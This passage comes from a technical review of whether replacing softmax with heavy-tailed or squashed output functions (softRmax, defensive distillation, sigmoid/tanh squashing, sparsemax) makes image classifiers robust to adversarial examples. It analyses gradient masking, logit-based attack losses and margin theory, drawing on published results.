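Wang and Loog describe the same mechanism and consider it a source of robustness. They say it is not gradient obfuscation, which they define as an unnecessarily rough loss surface on which attacks get stuck in local optima. They are right by that definition, because the softRmax loss is smooth and rises steadily towards the tail.

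Under the broader definition introduced earlier, gradient masking occurs when gradient attacks miss adversarial inputs that exist, whatever shape the loss has. Yu and Xu, in *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, likewise describe the core of gradient masking as gradients that do not necessarily guide the attack well. If an image's logits move outward under attack even though it has an adversarial example within the budget, that is masking in this sense. The broader definition is more useful here because an attacker can remove the protection that comes from the tail by choosing another loss.

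Wang and Loog raised the number of BIM steps until accuracy levelled off, and softRmax remained much more accurate than softmax. This is a good test for a rough loss surface, where extra steps may help an attack get past small bumps. It cannot detect smooth gradients that point the wrong way, because extra steps only move the image farther in that direction. They also tried a transfer attack from a substitute network, which did less damage overall than the white-box attack. The transfer attack avoids softRmax's own gradients, but its weaker effect may only mean that the substitute was a poor match.

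Another experiment by Wang and Loog suggests the opposite. Their average-sample attack shifts each image in a fixed direction, given by the sign of the difference between the average image of a target class and the average image of its own class. The attack needs no gradients, yet against softRmax it did more damage than the white-box attack on eight of the ten MNIST digits. Against softmax, the white-box attack did more damage on all ten. A white-box attacker can also use the fixed direction, so a gradient attack that does worse than it is following misleading gradients. The experiment confirms that the tail defeats gradient attacks, but also shows that there were adversarial images for those attacks to find. Wang and Loog instead take the result as evidence that the tail makes the network more robust.

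### How softmax hides its own gradients

Softmax can also mask gradients, because very confident predictions make the cross-entropy gradient round to zero. According to Yu and Xu, this happens when the largest logit exceeds the runner-up by more than about 16.64 in half precision, 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. An attack that follows this gradient from a correctly classified image then stays at its starting point.

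They tested the same CIFAR-10 model on which Croce and Hein had found vanishing gradients. Most of its gaps were far above the single-precision limit, and many were in the thousands, too large even for double precision. The model's clean accuracy was 81.30%. Its measured robust accuracy was 79.12% after 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy, but only 40.07% when the same attack used a loss computed directly on the logits.

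Defensive distillation produces such gaps through its training procedure. Its inventors, led by Nicolas Papernot, proposed four steps:

1. Train a network with softmax applied to $z/T$, where the temperature $T$ is large.
2. Record the probabilities that this network gives to each training image at the same temperature. An image of a seven might get 80% for seven and 20% for one.
3. Train a second network of the same shape on these soft labels, again at temperature $T$.
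4. Use the second network with $T = 1$.

The soft labels were meant to reduce overfitting, and with it the blind spots where adversarial examples were thought to lie. Early results looked excellent. On MNIST, the success rate of an attack that changes a few pixels at a time fell from 91% at $T = 1$ to 24% at $T = 5$ and 0.5% at $T = 100$.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained the drop by measuring the logits. The average logit size was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled with $T = 100$. The distilled network had learned larger logits to compensate for the division by $T$, and step 4 then removed that division.

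A version of the few-pixel attack that used the logits also failed, but for a different reason. It treated changes in all logits as equally important. A change from $-100$ to $-90$ in the logit of a very unlikely class counted as much as a change of 10 in the leading class's logit, although only the second could affect the decision. Distillation magnified the irrelevant changes along with the relevant ones. Using the logits is therefore not enough unless the attack concentrates on those that affect the decision.

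Carlini and Wagner restored the attack by computing its gradients through $\mathrm{softmax}(z/T)$, the output function the defenders had replaced after training, and slightly changing the rule for choosing pixels. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, changing 36.4 pixels on average. On an ordinary network, the same attack succeeded on 86% and changed 45 pixels, but they note that the comparison is not entirely fair because they had adjusted the attack to work on distilled networks. The repair works because dividing by $T$ preserves the order of the logits, so an image that fools the rescaled classifier also fools the one in use.

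A month later, Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used stronger attacks to fool distilled MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks on 100% of images. The changes to the images were larger than for ordinary networks. With a randomly chosen target class on CIFAR-10, their average Euclidean length was 0.60 for the distilled network and 0.33 for the ordinary one. Resetting $T$ cannot have caused this difference, because it doesn't change any margin. Either the training enlarged the margins somewhat, or the attack was worse at finding the smallest change on the distilled network.

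*On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016) reported that FGSM succeeded on fewer than 1.5% of images at $T = 100$. Carlini and Wagner tried dividing the logits by $T$ here too, but FGSM still failed, and they could not explain why. This failure is weak evidence of robustness, because FGSM takes only one step and stronger attacks succeeded on networks trained in the same way. The 2018 survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* described distillation as an example of gradient masking.

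### Squashing the logits before softmax

Distillation has another gap, which needs no rescaling. A targeted attack tries to produce a particular wrong class $t$ by lowering $-\log p_t$, and the gradient of this loss is

$$(p_t - 1)\,\nabla_x z_t + \sum_{i \neq t} p_i \,\nabla_x z_i$$

When the probability $p_y$ of the correct class $y$ is near 1, $p_t$ is near 0, so the gradient is close to $\nabla_x z_y - \nabla_x z_t$. This is a strong and useful signal, at least if the software computes the loss without taking the logarithm of zero. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) showed that even a targeted version of FGSM gets past defensive distillation.

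Tuna, Catak and Eskil (2022), in *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness*, set out to close this gap. They pass each logit through a sigmoid, which squashes it into the range from 0 to 1, or through tanh, which squashes it into the range from $-1$ to 1, and then apply softmax. As in distillation, they divide the logits by a temperature during training (20 for MNIST and 50 for CIFAR-10) and leave the division out at test time. For the sigmoid $\sigma$, the gradient of the loss becomes

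$$\sum_k (p_k - y_k)\,\sigma(z_k)\left(1 - \sigma(z_k)\right)\nabla_x z_k$$

where $y_k$ is 1 for the class in the loss and 0 for the others. Training pushes $\sigma(z_k)$ towards 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, and removing the temperature pushes it even closer. The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is then almost zero for every class, so targeted and untargeted attacks both lose their gradient.

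The squashing also caps confidence at 0.232 for the sigmoid and 0.450 for tanh when there are ten classes. The models give about this confidence to every prediction, so the gradients vanish even though the reported confidence is low. Low confidence therefore does not prevent gradient masking.

Tuna and colleagues tested six attacks on the images that each model originally classified correctly. These are the success rates on CIFAR-10, with a budget of 3/255 for the first four attacks and an equivalent Euclidean budget of 0.798 for the last two:

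| Attack | Ordinary | Distilled | Sigmoid | Tanh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 72.38% | 13.88% | 4.07% | 1.64% |
| Targeted FGSM | 22.84% | 21.36% | 0.56% | 0.23% |
| BIM | 93.53% | 15.01% | 2.61% | 0.95% |
| Targeted BIM | 57.36% | 57.22% | 0.46% | 0.22% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100.00% | 100.00% | 2.93% | 1.36% |
| DeepFool | 99.98% | 99.76% | 2.22% | 0.87% |

Clean accuracy was 83.95% for the ordinary network, 82.37% with the sigmoid and 80.15% with tanh. On MNIST, no attack fooled the sigmoid or tanh network on more than 0.38% of images, even at budgets where the Carlini-Wagner attack fooled the ordinary network every time.

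True robustness at this level would be extraordinary for small networks without adversarial training, and the figures show two of the usual signs of gradient masking. One step of FGSM succeeded more often than 20 steps of BIM on both squashed models. Doubling the budget also made almost no difference. With the sigmoid, FGSM's success rate went from 4.07% to 4.04%, and DeepFool's from 2.22% to 2.17%. Tuna and colleagues say that the method masks gradients, and regard this as its purpose. They attribute DeepFool's failure to the extra non-linearity, but DeepFool also uses gradients to estimate where the boundary lies, so vanishing gradients would be enough to explain it.

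They report no black-box attack or attack that bypasses the squashing. The Carlini-Wagner attack normally works on the logits, but they attacked the finished model, so its "logits" would have been the squashed values. Sigmoid and tanh are increasing, so they preserve the order of the original logits. An attacker could therefore ignore the squashing and attack $z$ directly, or put the temperature back. In floating point, several squashed values can round to the same number, so it would be prudent to check each resulting image on the complete model. Until someone runs this attack, the low success rates are not evidence of larger input margins.

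### Attacks computed on the logits

The general remedy is a loss that depends on the decision and leaves out the output function. The Carlini-Wagner margin loss is the logit margin with its sign reversed:

$$\mathrm{CW}(x, y) = -z_y + \max_{i \neq y} z_i$$

It is positive exactly when the classifier is wrong. At (2, 0) its gradient with respect to the logits is $(-1, 1)$, and it is the same at (0.8, 0.1), so the diversion caused by softRmax is gone. For targeted attacks, Carlini and Wagner minimise

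$$\max\left(\max_{i \neq t} z_i - z_t,\; -\kappa\right)$$

where a positive $\kappa$ makes the attack continue until the target class leads by that amount.

They chose this loss after comparing seven candidates on an ordinary network. Two of the candidates measured the gap between the target class and the highest-scoring other class, one using probabilities and the other using logits, so they differed only in whether the attack went through softmax. With random target classes on MNIST, the version with probabilities found adversarial examples for 44% to 74% of images, depending on how the attack kept pixel values valid. The version with logits found them for 100%. Cross-entropy also succeeded every time but needed larger changes to the image because its gradient varied too much, averaging $2^{-20}$ around the original image and $2^{-1}$ at the nearest adversarial example.

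Croce and Hein's difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the margin by another gap:

$$\mathrm{DLR}(x, y) = \frac{\max_{i \neq y} z_i - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

Here $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits. Adding a constant to every logit cancels in each difference, and multiplying every logit by a positive constant cancels in the ratio. The margin loss has only the first invariance. With the first class correct, the losses respond to a shift of 10 and a rescaling by 10 as follows:

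| Loss | (4, 2, 1) | (14, 12, 11) | (40, 20, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy with softmax | 0.170 | 0.170 | 0.000000002 |
| Cross-entropy with softRmax | 0.907 | 1.091 | 1.082 |
| Carlini-Wagner margin | −2 | −2 | −20 |
| DLR | −0.667 | −0.667 | −0.667 |

The decision is the same in all three columns, but only DLR has the same value in all of them. The margin loss is not scale-invariant. This seldom matters for PGD under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, which uses only the sign of the gradient, but Croce and Hein point out that an extreme rescaling could still mask the gradient. DLR needs at least three classes, so it cannot be used to test a two-class model.

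In their comparison on models built to resist $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the adaptive version of PGD left an average robust accuracy of 54.00% with cross-entropy, 49.46% with the margin loss and 48.53% with DLR. But no loss is best on every model. Yu and Xu found that the margin loss and DLR were slightly weaker than cross-entropy on several adversarially trained networks, and suggest this is because those two losses don't use most of the logits. Their alternative keeps cross-entropy and rescales the logits at every step so that the top two differ by about 1. On one CIFAR-10 network, 100 attack steps left 45.75% robust accuracy with cross-entropy, 45.81% with the margin loss, 46.89% with DLR and 43.57% with the rescaled loss.

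In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, presented in April 2026, Al-Najjar and Jelasity combine two losses, using cross-entropy to initialise the attack and DLR for the main search. On a robust CIFAR-100 network, cross-entropy alone left 44.06% accuracy, DLR alone 39.59%, and the combination 39.00%, each in about 215 seconds. AutoAttack's targeted DLR attack reached 38.81% but took 1,241 seconds. Starting with DLR was consistently weaker than starting with cross-entropy. Al-Najjar and Jelasity also mention *MOS-Attack* (2025), which optimises several losses at once.

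All of this work concerns networks that use softmax, but the order-preservation proof means an attacker can also apply it to softRmax. The attacker takes the logits of a network trained with softRmax, applies softmax to them and runs the usual attacks. When the logits equal the target $(1, 0, \ldots, 0)$ with ten classes, softmax gives the correct class a probability of 0.232, so the cross-entropy gradient is far from saturated. Any adversarial image found this way also fools the original classifier.

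## Does training with a different output function move the decision boundary farther from the data?

Training with a different output function can move the boundary farther from the data, because the output function is part of the loss, which determines the weights the network learns. But heavy tails have no general advantage. In linear models, training with softmax slowly approaches the boundary with the largest possible margin, while some heavy-tailed losses lead to one with a smaller margin. The softRmax loss behaves like squared error near its targets, and image classifiers trained with squared error have gained one to five percentage points in robust accuracy against perturbations of up to 2/255.

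### From logit margins to input margins

The Lipschitz constant $L$ of a network is a bound on how far its logits can move per unit of change in its input. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, use it to convert a logit margin $M$ into a guaranteed input margin. If an attacker changes an image by $\delta$, the logit vector moves by at most $L\lVert\delta\rVert$. The gap between two logits then changes by at most $\sqrt{2}$ times that distance, with equality when one logit falls as much as the other rises. The predicted class therefore cannot change until $\sqrt{2}\,L\lVert\delta\rVert$ reaches $M$, which gives

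$$\text{input margin} \;\geq\; \frac{M}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

in the Euclidean norm. Rescaling the logits changes $M$ and $L$ by the same factor, so it leaves the guarantee where it was. A larger logit margin is no evidence of robustness unless $L$ has grown by less.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a version that treats the last layer separately. For the correct class $y$ and another class $i$, the gap $z_y - z_i$ divided by $\lVert w_y - w_i \rVert$ is the distance from the features $h$ to the boundary between the two classes. Dividing again by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers converts this distance into a guaranteed margin in pixel space. So training can enlarge the margin by moving the features away from the boundary or by making the earlier layers stretch the input less.

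The exact value of $L$ is computationally hard to find for a large network, and multiplying bounds for the separate layers overestimates it. On a small network trained in the ordinary way, Tsuzuku and colleagues estimated that their computed value of $L$ was about 40 times too large. When they replaced it with the steepest slope they could find around each image, the ratio of logit margin to slope came within a factor of two of the smallest perturbation found by the DeepFool attack. The ratio is therefore informative, but a researcher who reports only the logit margin omits the slope needed to calculate it.

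### Why softRmax might widen the margin

Wang and Loog argue that a network which already classifies its training images correctly can lower its loss further either by moving the boundary away from the images or by making the probabilities change more steeply at the boundary, so that they reach 1 sooner. A softmax network can always make the change steeper, because larger weights increase every correct logit margin without moving the boundary. Once the probabilities are close to 1, the gradients are tiny, so a badly placed boundary hardly moves.

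Under softRmax, larger weights would push the logits past their targets, so training can lower the loss only by widening the margin. Wang and Loog illustrate this on two small two-dimensional data sets, one linearly separable and one made of two interlocking crescents. The softmax boundary stayed close to a few training points while the transition between classes sharpened, whereas the softRmax boundary settled farther from those points.

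The Lipschitz bound gives a more exact version of the argument. Suppose two training images of different classes are a distance $D$ apart and a network maps them exactly to $e_1$ and $e_2$. These targets are $\sqrt{2}$ apart, so $L$ is at least $\sqrt{2}/D$. Each image has a logit margin of 1. If $L$ has its lowest possible value, the guaranteed input margin is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}\cdot\sqrt{2}/D} = \frac{D}{2}$$

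which puts the boundary exactly halfway between the images, as far from both as it can be.

But the softRmax loss doesn't require $L$ to be that low. A flexible network could keep its logits at $e_1$ for 99% of the way from the first image to the second, then switch to $e_2$ just before reaching the second. The training loss on both images would be zero, and the second image would have an input margin of at most $D/100$. Wang and Loog derive their argument for a linear map and extend it to networks by replacing the weights with the gradient of the logits, which can be small at every training image and very large in between. The argument is sound for models too rigid to switch this abruptly, but for deep networks it depends on the architecture and training algorithm favoring smooth functions. Wang and Loog warn that a larger logit margin does not imply a larger input margin, and in their experiments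 they divide the gradient's size by the logit margin, a measure they call the magnitude-margin ratio.

### Softmax and the maximum margin

The other half of the argument, that softmax leaves the boundary where it is, conflicts with a theorem. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, studied linear classifiers on data that some linear boundary separates perfectly. The cross-entropy loss then has no minimum at any finite weights, so gradient descent makes the weights grow forever. Soudry and colleagues proved that after $t$ steps

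$$w(t) = \hat{w}\,\log t + \rho(t)$$

where $\hat{w}$ points in the maximum-margin direction and the remainder $\rho(t)$ grows so slowly that it stops mattering. The maximum-margin boundary is the one whose closest training point is as far away as possible. In the two-class case it solves

$$\min_w \lVert w \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_n\, w \cdot x_n \geq 1 \text{ for every training point } n$$

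with labels $y_n$ of $1$ or $-1$. They proved a similar result for softmax with any number of classes.

The proof relies on the same saturation that Wang and Loog consider harmful. With an exponential tail, a training point with logit margin $m$ contributes to the gradient roughly in proportion to $e^{-m}$. As the weights grow, the contributions of distant points vanish much faster than those of the points nearest the boundary. The nearest points eventually determine almost all of the gradient, and training moves the boundary away from them until its distance from the nearest points is as large as possible.

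The margin approaches its maximum very slowly. The gap shrinks only like $1/\log t$, where $t$ is the number of training steps, while the loss falls like $1/t$. Halving the gap requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million. So Wang and Loog's description of a boundary that seems stuck fits the theory well if training stops after a realistic number of epochs.

For linear classifiers, softmax approaches the maximum-margin boundary, and softRmax cannot find one farther from the closest training points. SoftRmax may reach a good boundary sooner, because its loss has a minimum at finite weights, but whether that boundary is as good depends on the data. Zero softRmax loss requires every training point to satisfy $y_n\, w \cdot x_n = 1$ exactly, whereas the maximum-margin problem allows larger values. The two solutions can therefore coincide only if all training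 points are equally far from the maximum-margin boundary.

The maximum margin is also measured in Euclidean distance. Under the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the distance from a point $x$ to a linear boundary is $|w \cdot x|$ divided by the sum of the absolute values of the weights, so a different direction of $w$ may maximize the margin.

### What carries over to deep networks

Soudry and colleagues extend the theorem to deep networks in two restricted cases. In the first, the features entering the last layer stop changing and are linearly separable, and the last layer converges to the maximum-margin boundary between the classes in those features. The second case is a ReLU network, whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. The theorem holds there if training adjusts only one layer, the loss goes to zero, and the units eventually stop switching on or off for every training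 image.

Neither case guarantees a minimum distance to the decision boundary in pixel space. Dividing the feature-space margin by the Lipschitz constant of the earlier layers gives a lower bound on that distance, but cross-entropy doesn't limit the constant. Soudry and colleagues say it is not yet clear how a preference for certain weights translates into a preference for certain functions of the input, except in special cases such as deep linear networks.

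They found the same slow pattern in a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, its training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003, the norm of its last layer grew from 20.3 to 27.5, and its validation error fell from 9.1% to 8.9%. The classifier kept improving slightly after it had fitted every training image, but these figures don't measure input margins.

The training algorithm also affects the margin. In a small example by Soudry and colleagues, gradient descent converged to the maximum-margin direction but the Adam algorithm did not, although both classified every training point correctly. Wang and Loog used Adam for their MNIST and CIFAR-100 networks and stochastic gradient descent for CIFAR-10, so the theorem would not describe all of their softmax baselines even if those networks were linear.

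### Losses with polynomial tails

A loss with a heavier tail than an exponential may not lead to the maximum margin. Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, analysed linear classifiers with any convex loss that approaches but never reaches zero as the logit margin $m$ grows. They proved that if the tail falls like $m^{-b}$, the weights converge to a definite direction, but one that may have a poor margin.

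This happens because distant points never lose their influence under a polynomial loss. The loss $1/(1+m)$, where $m$ is the logit margin, has slope $-1/(1+m)^2$. If one training point has twice the margin of another, its pull on the weights is about a quarter as strong once the weights are large, however much they grow after that. With the exponential loss $e^{-m}$, the ratio is about 1 to 22,000 when the margins are 10 and 20, and it keeps shrinking as the weights grow. In an illustration by Ji and colleagues with one negative cloud of points and two positive ones, one of the positive clouds pulls the boundary away from the maximum-margin position under both polynomial losses they tried, but not under the exponential loss.

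Ji and colleagues also show that with $n$ training points and a tail of $m^{-b}$, the margin is at least of the order of $n^{-1/(b+1)}$, and that on some data sets it is no larger than this order. For $b = 1$, a hundred times as many points could reduce the margin to a tenth. This is a worst case, and the margin may be much larger on ordinary data.

Tempered softmax with $t = 2$ has a tail of this kind. With ordinary cross-entropy on two classes, its loss is about $1/m$ when the logit margin $m$ is large. The theorem doesn't strictly cover this loss, which isn't convex for badly misclassified points, but the explanation still applies because it concerns only the tail. A heavy tail in the gap between logits is therefore some reason to expect smaller input margins rather than larger ones.

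softRmax is also polynomial, so it would be easy to conclude that Ji and colleagues have refuted Wang and Loog. They haven't. Their theorem requires a loss that keeps falling as the logit margin grows, while the softRmax loss reaches zero at a finite target and rises again beyond it.

### softRmax as squared error

Write $r$ for the distance from the logits to the correct target $e_y$. The softRmax loss is

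$$-\log p_y = \log\left(1 + \sum_{k \neq y} \frac{r^2}{\lVert z - e_k \rVert^2}\right)$$

Near $e_y$, the squared distance to each of the other $K-1$ targets is close to 2, and $\log(1+u)$ is close to $u$ when $u$ is small. The loss is therefore about

$$\frac{K-1}{2}\,\lVert z - e_y \rVert^2$$

which is squared error multiplied by a constant. With ten classes, a correct logit of 0.99 and zeros elsewhere, the exact loss is 0.000454 and the approximation gives 0.00045.

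The resemblance ends farther out. For two classes whose logits add up to 1, as they do at both targets, the losses at various logit margins are:

| Logit margin | Cross-entropy with softmax | Cross-entropy with softRmax | Squared-error approximation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.250 |
| 0.5 | 0.474 | 0.105 | 0.063 |
| 1 | 0.313 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.127 | 0.105 | 0.250 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.368 | 4.000 |

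Squared error heavily penalizes a point for being too far on the correct side of the boundary. softRmax penalizes it only mildly, because its loss on that side never exceeds $\log 2$.

This difference can change where the boundary falls. Suppose one class has a single training point at $-1$ and the other has two, at 1 and 5. The maximum-margin boundary is at 0, and a linear classifier with softmax approaches it as training continues. Squared error puts the boundary at 0.5, because it penalizes the output at 5 for exceeding its target, which tilts the whole line. The softRmax loss is lowest with the boundary at about 0.05. The smallest input margin is therefore 1 for softmax in the limit, 0.5 for squared error and about 0.95 for softRmax, which doesn't need endless training to reach that margin.

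When a linear model can fit every target exactly, training from zero weights leads to the same solution with softRmax as with squared error. The gradient of either loss is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the learned weights are always a combination of those inputs. Only one such combination fits every target, and it is the exact solution with the smallest weights. Soudry and colleagues cite this as a known result for squared error.

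HarMax also has a finite minimum. In a toy problem with one point in each of two classes, Baek and colleagues found that the norm of the weights levelled off under the harmonic loss but kept growing under cross-entropy. Multiplying all of HarMax's distances by the same factor doesn't change its loss, so training can't lower the loss that way. However, the shape of the loss near a class centre depends on the exponent $n$ and matches that of squared error only when $n = 2$.

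### Squared error in image classifiers

Because of this resemblance, experiments with squared error are useful evidence about softRmax. *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) contains a theorem and attack results.

Hu and colleagues study two classes that occupy separate regions with a gap between them. Their network has one hidden layer, which is so wide that training behaves almost like linear regression on fixed features. They prove that, with high probability, a network trained with squared error classifies everything correctly and keeps its decision boundary at least a constant distance from both regions. This minimum distance does not shrink as the training set grows, and the guarantee covers test images as well as training images. But they don't specify how large the distance is, and there is no matching proof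 that cross-entropy would do worse.

In their experiments, Hu and colleagues changed only the loss and chose the better of two settings for the learning rate and batch size. Their targets were $K$ points spread as far apart as possible on a sphere. The unit vectors used by softRmax have the same arrangement, apart from a shift and rescaling. Pang and colleagues' Max-Mahalanobis center loss uses this arrangement too, for the features.

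The table gives robust accuracy in per cent, averaged over five training runs, at an $\ell_\infty$ budget of 2/255, a quarter of the usual budget for CIFAR-10. None of the networks had adversarial training.

| Data and network | Cross-entropy: PGD | Cross-entropy: AutoAttack | Squared error: PGD | Squared error: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.81 | 2.74 | 30.53 | 4.10 |
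| CIFAR-10, Wide ResNet | 1.04 | 0.33 | 37.47 | 5.37 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | 2.31 | 0.99 | 13.76 | 3.67 |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 0.83 | 0.42 | 6.48 | 2.73 |

AutoAttack removes most of the substantial advantage that squared error appears to have under 100 steps of PGD, leaving between 1.4 and 5.0 percentage points. At 4/255, no network kept more than 0.16% accuracy against AutoAttack. At 8/255, all of them fell to zero, although the Wide ResNet trained with squared error on CIFAR-10 still had 7.88% accuracy under PGD.

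Hu and colleagues noticed one reason attacks on such networks can fail. If the output for an image equals its target, an attacker who maximises squared error may double the output, which makes the prediction more confident without changing the class. softRmax diverts attacks in the same way. Hu and colleagues also tried an attack that changes the angle between the output and the target, and it worked much better than maximising squared error. The PGD figures in the table come from another variant, usually the strongest, which applies softmax and cross-entropy to the class probabilities the network estimates.

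Even that variant missed many of the images that AutoAttack fooled. On CIFAR-10, the missed images made up about 26% of all test images for ResNet-18 and 32% for the Wide ResNet. This is probably because softmax is nearly flat when its inputs lie between 0 and 1. With ten classes and an input of 1 for the correct class, each wrong class has a probability of 0.085, so the gradient pushes towards all nine equally rather than towards the nearest. The same could happen when softmax is applied to the logits of a network trained with softRmax. AutoAttack's targeted attacks avoid the problem by aiming at one wrong class at a time.

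The remaining gain may be real, since it appears in all four comparisons and is larger than the variation between training runs. Tests with random noise, which involve no gradients, also favored squared error for the Wide ResNet. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.2 on pixel values from 0 to 1, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 60.91% with squared error and 56.63% with cross-entropy. ResNet-18 showed little difference, at 70.16% and 69.71%. But even if the boundary moved, it didn't move far, since more than 94% of test images were misclassified after a change of at most 2/255 per pixel.

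These results may not transfer exactly to softRmax. With unit vectors as targets for squared error, Hu and colleagues' CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet never fully fitted its training data and had a clean accuracy of 89.75%, compared with 95.02% when the targets were the points on the sphere. Shifting and rescaling the targets can evidently affect training a lot, even though it leaves their geometry unchanged.

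### Sparsemax and the separation margin

Sparsemax and entmax come with a margin built into their loss. They cannot use ordinary cross-entropy, because the logarithm is infinite whenever the correct class has a probability of exactly zero. Blondel (2018), in *Learning Classifiers with Fenchel-Young Losses*, instead constructs a matching loss for each output function, and *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses* (2019) develops the method further. If the output function chooses the probabilities that maximise $\sum_j p_j z_j + H(p)$, where $H$ rewards spreading the probability out, the loss is

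$$\max_p \left[\sum_j p_j z_j + H(p)\right] - z_y$$

With Shannon's entropy as $H$, this loss is the usual cross-entropy with softmax. With two classes and the $H$ that defines sparsemax, it equals $(1-m)^2/4$ for logit margins $m$ between $-1$ and 1. This matches the squared-error approximation above, except that the loss stays at zero for every margin larger than 1, so points that far on the correct side contribute no gradient.

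The separation margin of a loss is the smallest logit margin at which the loss is exactly zero. According to *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, a loss in this family has a separation margin when its output function can be sparse enough to give one class all the probability. Cross-entropy with softmax has none because it never reaches zero. *Sparse and Structured Hopfield Networks* (2024) gives the separation margin for $\alpha$-entmax as $1/(\alpha - 1)$, which is 1 for sparsemax and 2 for 1.5-entmax.

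However, this margin is measured in logits, so a network can reach it by increasing its weights. Suppose the training points are at $-1$ and 1, and a linear classifier has a logit gap of $a(x - c)$, with the boundary at $c$. With $a = 1$ and $c = 0$, both points have a logit margin of 1 and are at a distance of 1 from the boundary. With $a = 10$ and $c = 0.9$, the logit margins are 19 and 1, so the sparsemax loss is still zero, but the point at 1 is only 0.1 from the boundary. Training stops at whichever zero-loss solution it reaches first. Ji and colleagues describe the same weakness in the perceptron, an early learning algorithm that stops once it makes no errors and doesn't guarantee a reasonable margin.

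A small penalty on the size of the weights would change this. Among all solutions with zero loss, it favours the one with the smallest weights, which for a linear classifier is the maximum-margin solution. In a deep network, the penalty applies to the weights of every layer and limits the Lipschitz constant only indirectly, unlike methods that constrain the constant itself.

A test of sparsemax against attacks should therefore train the sparsemax network and its softmax baseline with the same weight penalty. The attack should use the gradient of a loss computed on the logits, such as the DLR loss, because the sparsemax loss's gradient is exactly zero on every image whose logit margin is above 1.

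## What happened when softmax was replaced by a heavy-tailed function and attacked?

Networks trained with softRmax kept far more accuracy than softmax networks when simple gradient attacks altered colour photographs. The advantage mostly vanished under attacks that don't follow softRmax's gradient, and on MNIST some attacks harmed softRmax networks more than softmax networks. All the direct evidence comes from two studies. Wang and Loog ran the original experiments in 2022. Ingendaa repeated most of them and added two attacks in *Analysis and exploration of polynomial activation function* (2024), a bachelor's thesis at Radboud University supervised by Loog.

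### The 2022 experiments

Wang and Loog trained pairs of networks that differed only in the output function. For MNIST, they used a network with four convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. For CIFAR-10, they trained VGG16, a standard 16-layer design, from random weights, and for CIFAR-100, they fine-tuned a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet. A fourth task used only the digits 3 and 7. They used no adversarial training or data augmentation.

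They then attacked each network with FGSM and ten-step BIM, following the gradient of that network's own loss. The table gives accuracy in per cent at two budgets:

| Data | Output function | Clean | FGSM, 0.1 | FGSM, 0.3 | BIM, 0.1 | BIM, 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 3 and 7 | softmax | 99.75 | 77.18 | 18.69 | 71.64 | 0.24 |
| | softRmax | 99.95 | 95.88 | 88.71 | 94.90 | 66.24 |
| MNIST | softmax | 96.80 | 48.30 | 0.41 | 53.49 | 0.02 |
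| | softRmax | 97.78 | 75.55 | 49.30 | 69.73 | 33.94 |
| CIFAR-10 | softmax | 80.31 | 17.62 | 13.95 | 10.39 | 4.83 |
| | softRmax | 80.28 | 49.93 | 41.03 | 44.25 | 18.11 |
| CIFAR-100 | softmax | 61.43 | 11.23 | 6.78 | 1.94 | 0.05 |
| | softRmax | 61.04 | 19.31 | 11.04 | 9.06 | 2.16 |

softRmax did better in every comparison under attack and cost at most 0.4 percentage points of clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, BIM at the smaller budget left it with about four times the accuracy of softmax. The gain on CIFAR-100 was much smaller in absolute terms. Wang and Loog add that softRmax alone can outperform published defences based on attention mechanisms on the CIFAR sets, but they made no comparison with adversarial training.

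The paper doesn't state the units of the attack budget, ε. Ingendaa found that the published code standardises the images, so ε probably applies to standardised values. The CIFAR-10 budgets would then be about 6/255 and 19/255, the second more than twice the usual one. On MNIST, where pixels range from 0 to 1 with a standard deviation of about 0.31, the budgets would be about 0.03 and 0.09, well below the usual 0.3. If the attacks used unstandardised pixels instead, the CIFAR-10 budgets would be larger, at about 26/255 and 77/255.

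The CIFAR-10 figures are hard to accept as true robust accuracy because the attack budgets are so large. Hu and colleagues' undefended squared-error networks had almost no accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255, while the softRmax network kept 18.11% under BIM at a budget almost five times as large. A weak attack is a likelier explanation than real robustness, though the comparison isn't conclusive because the architectures differ.

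### What extra steps could and could not do

The version of BIM in these experiments has a fixed total reach. Wang and Loog divide the budget by the number of steps $T$, so each step changes every pixel by $\varepsilon/T$. If the gradient's sign is positive for a pixel in $u$ steps and negative in $d$ steps, that pixel ends up changed by

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{T}\,(u - d)$$

BIM moves a pixel to the edge of the budget only if the sign of the gradient at that pixel never changes. A pixel that moves up in seven steps and down in three uses only 40% of the budget. This may be why BIM did less damage than the single-step FGSM to the softmax network on MNIST at the smaller budget.

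Raising $T$ divides the attack's path into smaller steps without making it longer. If the softRmax gradient moves an image outward for the first half of the steps and back for the second half, the attack finishes where it started, whether it has 10 steps or 1,000. A PGD attack with larger steps relative to the budget could reverse direction and still have enough steps left to reach the decision boundary.

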